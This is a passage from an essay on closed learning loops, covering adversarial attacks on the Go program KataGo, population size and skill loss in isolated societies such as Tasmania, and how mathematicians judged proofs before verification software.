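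The researchers built an *adversary*, a program trained only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's internals. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it started winning.

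The first adversary found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

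It does this without being good at Go. It plays so that KataGo builds a long chain of stones that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs this way.

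KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle. The spinning-top picture may still be roughly right about strong players facing one another, but this cycle includes a player weaker than a club player as well as a superhuman program, and there was no reason to train KataGo against opponents that weak.

### Why a perfect referee was not enough

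The rules scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but the selection of games was flawed. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, a KataGo developer explained that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few to learn them well. Rings also come in a huge number of variants, depending on their size, the space inside them, and the state of the groups around them. The network's knowledge of ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to fights involving rings.

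A verifier guarantees that each result is true, but not that the loop has covered the situations that matter, which Schaul's coverage condition requires. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs play a finite number of games, nearly all against an opponent with the same habits and blind spots.

### Can more training close the gaps?

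Such gaps might be rare and fixable with more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started a small fraction of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions and later added positions from newer attacks. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the older design was to blame.

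| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Modified ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
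| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. Normally it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. According to the KataGo developer, the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule does. That rule almost never affects the right move, so training did little to teach the network the exception.

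These results give the reply some support. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once the defender searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with far more training of this sort, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical.

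But the patches generalized badly. The patched programs learned to handle the rings they had seen, then lost to other rings that people find no harder. Rare positions also still matter, because a position that comes up in one self-play game in a million can come up in most games against an opponent who steers toward it.

Newer work leaves the matter open. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates the older type of layer with transformer layers. This design cut the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%, but the estimates come from 24 games that Wang's adversary had already played, not from games against an attacker trained to beat the new network. KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, after more than 100 million training games. Nobody seems to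 have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

Because the network design seems unlikely to be the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play against a single, identical opponent. They suggest training against a population instead, but neither they nor Wang's team trained a Go program in a league, and nobody in these studies attacked AlphaStar with a purpose-built adversary. The evidence that a league would have prevented the ring mistake is therefore indirect. It comes from AlphaStar's ablations and from smaller systems, such as the one in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), where a language model writes small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Training each program against all its predecessors makes the programs robust in general.

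League training is still in use. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes racing agents that face opponents from a fixed pool of 20 varied ones a quarter of the time, because self-play alone leaves out some competitive situations. But variety doesn't always help. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found no significant gain from rotating varied teammates through training in one cooperative task, where no agent was trying to exploit another.

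A closed loop can search for its own weaknesses without outside information, but the search takes compute. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents were trained to find weaknesses, and each used as many chips as a main agent. How much the remaining weaknesses matter depends on what leads the system into them, which in Go is the opponent. Research has no such opponent, but researchers deliberately take on unfamiliar problems, where a method that has worked on every familiar case may fail.

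## Isolated human societies: group size, contact and lost skills

The AlphaStar league kept frozen copies of its old players, so current players could still train against strategies that had fallen out of use. A society without writing has no such store, and a skill survives only if someone learns it before the last people who practise it die. Small isolated societies are therefore a useful test of closed loops, because they can lose results as well as accumulate them.

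At the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and the people on either side lived separately for around 10,000 years. They began with what their ancestors had known, and almost no ideas reached them from outside. Nature still provided materials and observations, and it tested their tools, since a bad net catches few fish. That test is reliable over many seasons but noisy from day to day, so people also had to judge who was good at something and copy them. Selection therefore relied on people's judgment, which results in nature slowly corrected. Knowledge accumulated through imperfect copying from one generation to the next. The variety of people searching for improvements depended on population size and how much groups mixed, which differed enormously between regions.

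### Five regions cut off by the sea

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the observation that an idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. In his simplest model,

growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

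where *p* is the population and *g* is research productivity per person. He also assumed that, for most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed. Together these assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of the population rises in proportion to its size, which is much faster than exponential growth.

World population fitted this fairly well until recently. By Kremer's figures, it grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, when there were about 4 million people. Growth averaged 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from then to 1600, when there were about 545 million. Growth kept accelerating until the later twentieth century, then levelled off, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

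A trend over time can't show what caused what, because many other things changed along with population. The separated regions offer a different test. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. Kremer compared the regions around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, and calculated the densities his model predicts after setting its one free parameter to match the Old World.

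| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | (matched) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The model does reasonably well for Australia and Tasmania but underestimates the Americas by a factor of six. Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World comes first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars, then mainland Australia and then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 different orders, so if technology were unrelated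 to land area, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island as a fifth region would make it 1 in 120.

Those odds count against coincidence, but they don't show that the number of inventors was the cause. Larger regions also have more minerals, climates, and plants and animals to domesticate. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement, and Kremer relied on a magazine article, Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, for the tools missing from Tasmania. Tasmania's population density wasn't clearly different from the mainland's, although Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert.

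Contact seems to have mattered as well as group size. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

In Kremer's basic equation, a small population's technology advances slowly but never declines. Kremer noted that Tasmanians had once made bone tools and later stopped, and suggested in a footnote that technology might decay when there were too few people to replace what was lost. He thought such decay mattered little for the world as a whole.

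### How a skill can decline when everyone copies the best

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, centred his account of Tasmania on that decay. When Europeans arrived, he writes, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds of more specialized tools. Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing items, but the archaeological record shows others disappearing. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Fish bones vanish at around the same time as bone tools, although one archaeologist has argued that they came from the stomachs of seals.

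In Henrich's model, some skills can decline while others improve, with no change in anyone's intelligence. Suppose *N* people learn a skill, such as making nets, by trying to copy the most skilled person. Copying usually loses something, and the most common result is worse than the expert's by an amount *a*. Results also vary, with a spread of *b*, so a few learners get lucky and do better than the expert. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail.

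The change in average skill over one generation is the sum of a gain and a loss. The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. With this distribution, the best of *N* people is on average *b* ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss comes from copying badly. Because of the long upper tail, the average copy is a little better than the most common one, so the average loss is *a* − 0.577*b*. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.) Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

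change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero. Rearranging gives ln *N* = *a*/*b* − 0.577, so the critical number of learners is

*N*\* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 0.577</sup>

With fewer learners than this, average skill falls from one generation to the next.

For example, a skill that is hard to copy, with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1, has a critical number of *e*<sup>7.423</sup>, or about 1,670 learners. In a pool of 4,000, the best person is 8.29 above the average and copying loses 7.42, so average skill rises by 0.87 each generation. In a pool of 800, the best person is only 6.68 above the average, so average skill falls by 0.74 each generation. The pool of 800 is Henrich's rough figure for Tasmania, which he gets by starting from 4,000 people and leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise the skill. An easier skill, with *a*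 = 5, needs only about 83 learners and keeps improving in both pools.

On this account, an inventive Tasmanian could have rediscovered a lost technique many times, and it would have faded each time because too few people could copy it well. A larger *a* makes decline more likely, while a larger *b* speeds up progress because it gives the next generation a more skilled person to copy. If copying were perfect, *a* and *b* would both be zero and skill would never change.

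Extra people add much less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's equation, where doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69*b* to the gain per generation, because everyone copies one person and the other attempts add nothing. Kremer's assumption suits people who work on different problems and pool the answers, while Henrich's suits people who all attempt the same thing. Anyone writing a growth equation for AI research has to make the same choice when specifying how much each extra researcher adds.

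### The dispute over the evidence

Tasmania is a single case, so Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact, counting both the tools and their parts. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as 16. Islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. Two earlier studies had found no effect of population size, but Kline and Boyd argued that they were not proper tests because they used continental peoples whose contact with their neighbours was unknown.

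Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the theory and the evidence. They argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference in simulations where everyone copies a parent or follows the majority. On Tasmania, they said that bone points are the only artefact the islanders are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which all seem harder to make.

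They also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running short. Only two found the predicted effect. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which Collard himself had co-written. In its sample of 40 societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts.

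Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical number of learners stays the same. They also said that the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which a census of one group doesn't measure if it has regular contact with others. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depended on it.

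The reply about parents is sound, provided learners can tell who is best, but the critics have the stronger case on Tasmania. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first, and making bone points looks like one of the easier ones. Henrich thought Tasmanians had probably used some of the lost bone tools to make warm clothing, which would be a harder skill, but this is an inference. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, also object that the model works only if it assumes implausibly high levels of skill. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less in such models when complexity means how much the parts of a thing depend on one another, instead of how hard it is to copy. The point about shared knowledge is fair, but it makes the theory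 hard to test because nobody recorded how often most past groups met.

Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, holds up better. Its climate was at least as harsh as Tasmania's, and its people also lived on seals, shellfish and birds. But they were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. They had bows, several kinds of net, barbed spears and sewn capes. Isolation might therefore explain why Tasmanians lacked this equipment, whether they lost it or never developed it, but living on a cold coast doesn't.

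### When too much contact slows progress

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested whether a group does best when everyone can see everyone else's work. In the experiment, 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game about inventing a remedy for a virus. On each of 72 turns, a player mixed three ingredients, chosen from an initial set of six, and saw the mixture's score.

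Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, starting two separate lines of development, A and B. In each line, the new ingredient made better mixtures possible, and the best of these unlocked another ingredient. The first three steps of each line did not depend on the other line, but the fourth required the third ingredient from both.

The students played in groups of six. In 12 of the groups, every player saw the results of all five others after every turn. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair, each for three turns, before returning to their own.

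| Reached the third step of | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Line B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both lines | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that completed both lines went on to combine them. The fully connected groups had scored higher early on because good discoveries spread quickly. In nearly 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery. But this also drew everyone onto the same line, and by then a first attempt at the other line would have scored worse than the remedies they already had. On average, these groups had stopped improving by turn 35.

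Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress would depend on combining two lines. Full contact does less harm when progress doesn't depend on this. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which they discuss, players searched a map and could jump to any point on it, and better-connected groups did better. Copying was also effortless in the remedy game, so small groups did not face the risk of losing skills that they face in Henrich's model. Outside the laboratory, contact helps groups keep skills but hinders progress that depends on combining lines, and Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount to be best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd reached the same conclusion with a computer model in *Divide and conquer* (2018).

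Having more examples to copy can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over successive rounds when participants saw one person's planes, but not when they saw those of two or four people, even though they then had better planes available to copy. The extra planes may have overloaded their working memory. Hunter-gatherers partly avoid this problem by dividing knowledge between people. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but no one person knows them all.

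### Many copies of one AI model

Copies of an AI model avoid the problem that Henrich proposed for Tasmania. A copy of the model's parameters has every skill the original had, so *a* and *b* are both zero for the copying itself. Preserving a skill requires no minimum population, because one stored file is enough. But exact copying adds nothing new, so all progress has to come from the copies trying different things.

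Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much the number of copies would help. Suppose many copies each try to improve the same method, their results have a spread of *b*, and the developers keep only the best. The best of 1,000 independent attempts is about 6.9*b* above the average attempt, and the best of a million is about 13.8*b* above it. Going from 1,000 copies to a million therefore gives the same gain as keeping 1,000 copies and doubling the spread of their results. The exact figures assume that results follow a Gumbel curve, but for many other distributions too, the best result improves more slowly as the number of attempts grows.

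The attempts would probably not be independent, either. Copies of one model share their training and are likely to have many of the same ideas and blind spots, so a million of them might explore no more than a much smaller number of different researchers. A similar effect exists among people. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* found that when many people learn from one source, the population can behave as if it were far smaller than it is. Developers can add variety by giving copies different instructions or further training, or by mixing in other models. How much this helps is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of research.

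All of this assumes that somebody can recognize the best attempt, as the learners in Henrich's model always can. A verifier makes that easy. If a judge chooses instead, having more attempts also makes it more likely that the judge will pick one it has overrated.

The remedy game suggests that keeping teams of copies apart for a while, then letting them compare results, would be a useful precaution. Developers can arrange this far more easily than any human society could. But separation helps only if the teams follow different lines. Five of the partly connected groups failed to complete both lines, and in three of those five, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line. If each team is equally likely to choose either line, three teams will all choose the same one 25% of the time. If a shared habit gives each team a 90% chance of choosing line A, that rises to 73%.

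Even varied searchers need new problems to work on. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, simulated societies in which both techniques and problems could change. Unlimited growth was extremely rare and happened only when techniques and problems shaped each other's development. Most of the simulated societies ran out of resources. The simulation represents a whole culture as a string of ones and zeros, so it is weak evidence about real cultures, but its result is consistent with AdA, whose progress tailed off when its supply of tasks was no longer rich enough. Isolated societies got many of their problems from the weather, the sea and the animals they hunted, whereas mathematicians get most of theirs from earlier mathematics.

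## Human mathematics before proof-checking software

For more than two thousand years, mathematicians built on one another's results and checked proofs by reading them, looking for holes and deciding whether the argument convinced them. In principle, anyone can break a proof into steps so small that checking them takes no judgement, but almost nobody did this before software made it practical. Most results seem to have lasted even though mathematics relied on human judges and had no verifier.

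### How a community decides that a proof is right

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, recalls being suspicious as a graduate student when people relied on results without proving them. But when he asked, they could explain the proof or send him to someone who could. He also learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false, and some published proofs generally known to be incomplete. The most reliable version of the subject was in the minds of the people working on it, and the journals were only a partial record.

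Thurston estimated that getting a computer program to run at all takes a standard of correctness a couple of orders of magnitude higher than mathematicians demand of a proof. Yet large programs still have bugs, so ordinary mathematics can't be anywhere near formally correct. He thought its reliability came from people thinking critically about ideas. In his view, people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak.

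*False theorems in print?* describes how its author and the geometer Joe Harris came across a paper by a mathematician named Morin, which claimed that all four-dimensional shapes of a certain kind have an especially simple description. They saw immediately that the claim had to be wrong, and one of Harris's students later found the mistake. It helps that checking mathematics is relatively easy. As a blog post from the American Mathematical Society points out, testing a doubtful laboratory result may mean repeating the experiment, whereas a mathematical paper has everything on the page.

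Mathematicians can accept a proof well before it is fully written down. Thurston conjectured that every finite three-dimensional space without edges splits into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. Other mathematicians quickly started using his proof, relying on partial notes, their trust in him, and the opinions of experts he had talked it through with. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and other parts were the reverse. The experts turned out to be right, as other people published proofs of Thurston's result, and Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002–03 by a different method, as Thurston had expected. But *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston wasn't a neutral witness, since he was defending his own work against a paper that had used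 it as a warning.

Knowledge that depends on a community can also fade. Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems in quick succession about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. Many people decided that he was finishing off the subject and left it, although plenty of approachable questions remained, and newcomers found his papers too hard. By 1993 he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what the experts had once known. The main theorems were in print, but as in Henrich's model of lost skills, preserving the knowledge required enough people to learn it. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his later remark that mathematics exists only in a living community.

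### Can judgement train itself?

Quintin Pope suggested that a learner can teach itself whenever it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, because it can generate many answers and learn from the ones it rates highest. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes agrees but adds that judgement can also improve with practice, even with no ground truth to correct it. He gives the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside his colleagues but had such a good sense for the right concepts that he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

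Byrnes is right that mathematicians did this without proof checkers, but "no ground truth" is too strong. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> + 1 is prime, which is true for *n* = 0 to 4. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides the next one, 4,294,967,297. That calculation settled the matter regardless of anyone's intuition. Mathematicians constantly run into small, definite checks like this, such as when a counterexample turns up, two methods give different answers, or a new result contradicts an old one. These checks cover only a little of mathematics, but they train a sense of plausibility that people can use where no quick check exists.

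If so, judgement should stay good while such checks are frequent and get worse when they become rare or people start ignoring them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls the mathematician's gut feeling "vibe" and asks how to make proof by vibe reliable. The history of Italian geometry partly answers that question.

### How the Italian school went wrong

From about 1885 to 1935, a group of mathematicians centred on Rome led the study of algebraic surfaces, the shapes that polynomial equations describe. The field had 30 to 40 leading contributors, about half of them Italian. They started with a nearly complete theory of curves and little else. Their greatest achievement, the classification of surfaces, still stands.

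De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, quote Guido Castelnuovo's account of how he and his colleagues worked. They imagined many example surfaces and sorted them into two groups, those that behaved as the theory of curves suggested and those that kept producing exceptions. When they guessed a property that should hold for both groups, they tested it on new examples and looked for a proof only if it passed. They had no verifier, but the examples gave them frequent small checks on their intuition. Castelnuovo also told readers which of his principles he had proved and which he was assuming.

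Federigo Enriques, his main collaborator, relied more on what he could "see". When a student said he couldn't see the truth of a statement the two of them had failed to prove, Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said the student might as well deny seeing the dog. Enriques valued what he called large-scale logic, a grasp of how a whole theory fits together, above the small-scale logic of single steps. De Toffoli and Fontanari accept this as a kind of rigour, but people who lacked his vision had no way to check it.

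In 1904 Enriques published a flawed proof of a theorem about surfaces, and everyone at first accepted it. The theorem equates two numbers that describe a surface. The first is the difference between the results of two ways of computing the surface's genus, a measure of its complexity. The second is the number of independent ways to slide a curve across the surface so that it becomes an essentially different curve. Enriques had shown that a curve could begin to move in the required number of ways, but not that it could continue, which isn't always possible.

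In a simple case, the plane *z* = 0 and the curved sheet *z* = *y*² touch along the *x*-axis. If a point on that axis moves sideways by a tiny distance ε, it stays on the plane and misses the sheet by ε². This is negligible compared with ε, so to a first approximation the point is still on both surfaces. But no real point off the axis lies on both.

Henri Poincaré soon proved the theorem with methods from analysis, so it was known to be true, but the Italians kept looking for a geometric proof. Enriques published another attempt in 1936 and called it fully rigorous. Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book posthumously, warned that the argument had many gaps. *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (Mumford 2011) went through the argument step by step and found the central idea correct. Enriques had seen that he needed to follow the movement beyond the first approximation, but he could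 not define precisely what that meant. Grothendieck's theory of schemes later supplied the definition.

Enriques's intuition was nearly always right, but that of Francesco Severi, the school's next leader, was not. In 1934 Severi claimed that a natural way of classifying sets of points on a surface always needs only finitely many parameters. David Mumford proved in 1968 that many surfaces need infinitely many. In 1946 Severi published a supposed proof that a surface of degree 6 can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth later constructed a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes.

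Outsiders were slow to notice the school's errors. Mumford says in an email, *Re: Errors in Mathematics* (1994), that the school did excellent work for some 50 years before it fell apart. The rest of the world gradually became sceptical, until people pointed out the mistakes in print. By then nobody was sure what the Italians had proved, yet Severi still gave a keynote speech at the international congress in 1950. Criticism inside the school didn't help much. *Francesco Severi* (2018), by Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo, describes a long and bitter quarrel in which Enriques perhaps had the right ideas but not the technique to carry them out, while Severi's replies added further errors.

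Mumford blames Severi's dictatorial temperament, which surely mattered, but the school's way of working also left it vulnerable to error. Enriques and Severi both offered arguments that other people couldn't check step by step, so it was hard for outsiders to tell that Enriques was a trustworthy guide and Severi wasn't. Members of the school had also learned their intuition from one another, so they were likely to share blind spots, much as KataGo shared its weakness against rings with the copy of itself that it trained against.

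Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the subject on algebra in the 1940s and 1950s, and Jean-Pierre Serre and Grothendieck took this much further. The new foundations made individual steps checkable and provided a new test for mistakes. Zariski and Weil extended geometry to number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Enriques's theorem is false in those systems, so any purported proof that uses only facts true in both settings must contain a mistake.

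Much of the old work survived. Kunihiko Kodaira recovered the classification of surfaces in modern terms, and Mumford used Grothendieck's methods to develop Enriques's ideas. In 1994 Mumford wrote that mathematicians were still occasionally finding correct results in the Italian literature.

### Wasan, mathematics in a nearly closed country

From the 1630s to the 1850s, Japan's government kept most foreigners out and allowed only limited trade with the Dutch, the Chinese and a few neighbours. The mathematics that developed there, called *wasan*, started from Chinese books, which supplied the abacus and a method for solving equations in one unknown.

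Many problems in Edo-period Japanese mathematics came from public challenges. Yoshida Mitsuyoshi's *Jinkōki*, first published in 1627, taught the arithmetic of trade and land measurement. His 1641 edition ended with 12 problems and no answers. Other authors published solutions and added harder problems of their own, which became a tradition. In 1671 Sawaguchi Kazuyuki posed 15 problems that were too hard for the Chinese method. Seki Takakazu answered them in 1674, using a new notation for equations with several unknowns.

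This small community made several discoveries that Europeans made independently. Seki described determinants, which help solve systems of equations, in 1683, about ten years before Gottfried Leibniz wrote about them. His work on the Bernoulli numbers came out in 1712, a year before Jakob Bernoulli's. In 1722 his student Takebe Katahiro gave π to about 40 decimal places. Takebe also found an infinite series that Euler later found independently. People also hung *sangaku*, painted wooden tablets showing geometry problems, at temples and shrines. One from 1822 had a theorem about chains of touching spheres that the English chemist Frederick Soddy published in 1937.

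Wasan had no tradition like Euclid's of deducing theorems from stated axioms. A tablet usually gave a problem, the answer and perhaps a formula, but not a derivation. Selection relied on rivals' judgement and on calculation. Rival schools attacked each other's solutions in print, sometimes for years, and anyone with an abacus could try a formula on particular numbers. Seki's first formula for 5×5 determinants was wrong because it always gave zero, and a later work he wrote with Takebe and Takebe's brother had a correct one.

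Numerical answers probably protected wasan from the kind of drift that ruined the Italian school, but they also favoured problems that had such answers. Wasan mathematicians worked out the areas and volumes of many curved shapes, but they had no general calculus linking areas to rates of change and no mathematical physics. Knowledge accumulated in books and tablets and through teachers, but schools kept some methods for licensed students, which slowed the spread of knowledge and limited who could improve on it. The isolation was never complete. In 1720 the government relaxed its ban on Chinese books that contained Western science, partly to improve the calendar. In 1872 a new school system adopted Western mathematics, and wasan soon faded.

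Wasan shows that a nearly closed community can keep producing correct and original mathematics for two centuries. The reason it stayed narrower than European mathematics is less clear, because Japan also had fewer mathematicians, less physics and no Euclidean tradition.

### The 1993 dispute over speculation

By the 1990s, ideas from string theory were producing striking mathematical claims, often without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics*, welcomed the ideas but thought that mathematicians had forgotten episodes like the Italian collapse. They argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for physics. Without proof, they warned, speculation goes wrong, nobody knows which results to rely on, and students learn bad habits. Speculators who claim full credit also leave little reward for whoever does the hard work of proof. They proposed that authors label unproved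 work clearly and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves it.

They worried about even a few errors because a proof can fail if any result it relies on is false. Suppose a new proof relies on 20 earlier results, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If each has a 5% chance of being false, that drops to about 36%. Mathematicians can keep building on earlier results for long only if the error rate is very low or people keep finding and removing the errors.

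False claims of a proof can also stop others from looking for one. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about quantum fields that Jaffe and his colleagues had been trying to prove. Jaffe's group stopped working on the problem and returned to it two years later, when no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs, and Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

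The replies were mixed. Atiyah, in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, agreed that authors should separate proofs from guesses, but thought the paper's overall attitude would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He argued that new ideas are often dubious at first, and that rigorous proofs had already confirmed many of the physicists' formulas. Borel expected mathematics to correct itself without prescribed rules, as it had in the past.

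Some of the replies supported the worriers. René Thom, whose later work Jaffe and Quinn had criticized, agreed with their account of him. He wrote that colleagues had kept him fairly rigorous until he won the Fields Medal in 1958, after which he followed his natural tendencies, with results he called eventually disastrous. The historian Jeremy Gray feared that the best speculative work could persuade even experts too easily. He cited Poincaré's prize-winning essay on the motion of planets, which contained a major mistake that two eminent judges had missed. The mistake might well have been published if Poincaré hadn't found it himself.

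Thurston replied with the essay on how communities check proofs. He used Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example because experts had quickly come to believe it based on its main ideas. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that the details were still unsettled in December 1993, and that only the details could decide the matter.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor did not get around until September 1994. Experts were right that the approach would work, but they didn't yet know how to complete it. Their judgement identified a promising argument well before anyone could verify it, which is extremely useful for choosing what to work on. It was much less reliable for telling whether the proof was complete.

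### Was mathematics ever closed?

One could object that none of this was a closed loop, because mathematics kept drawing on the outside world. Uhlenbeck, another respondent, wrote that mathematics had relied quite steadily on physics. Mechanics contributed to calculus, general relativity to the geometry of curved spaces, and quantum mechanics to the study of infinite-dimensional spaces. Commerce also contributed to arithmetic and astronomy to trigonometry, and wasan drew on the work of traders, surveyors and calendar-makers.

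The objection is right about where many problems and ideas came from, so mathematics as a whole was open to that kind of input. It is weaker on how mathematicians decided which results to accept. Physics can suggest that a formula is true, and a failed prediction can cast doubt on a calculation, but no observation shows that a proof is valid. Sometimes mathematics even helped physics. Jaffe and Quinn noted that string theorists had no experiments to test their ideas against, and that mathematicians had become their source of reliable facts.

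The tools that corrected Italian geometry came from other parts of mathematics, outside the Italian school. Zariski had studied in Rome under Castelnuovo but later adopted algebraic methods that the school had not used. Weil and Grothendieck also worked algebraically, and none of the three needed new measurements. The loop that failed was a community whose members had learned to see things in the same way, and mathematicians in the larger loop, which contained many such communities, corrected its errors.

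Nobody can say how much less mathematics there would have been without physics. The example of wasan suggests that progress would have continued but covered less ground, though one case with so many other differences can't settle the question.

### How long judgement lasts

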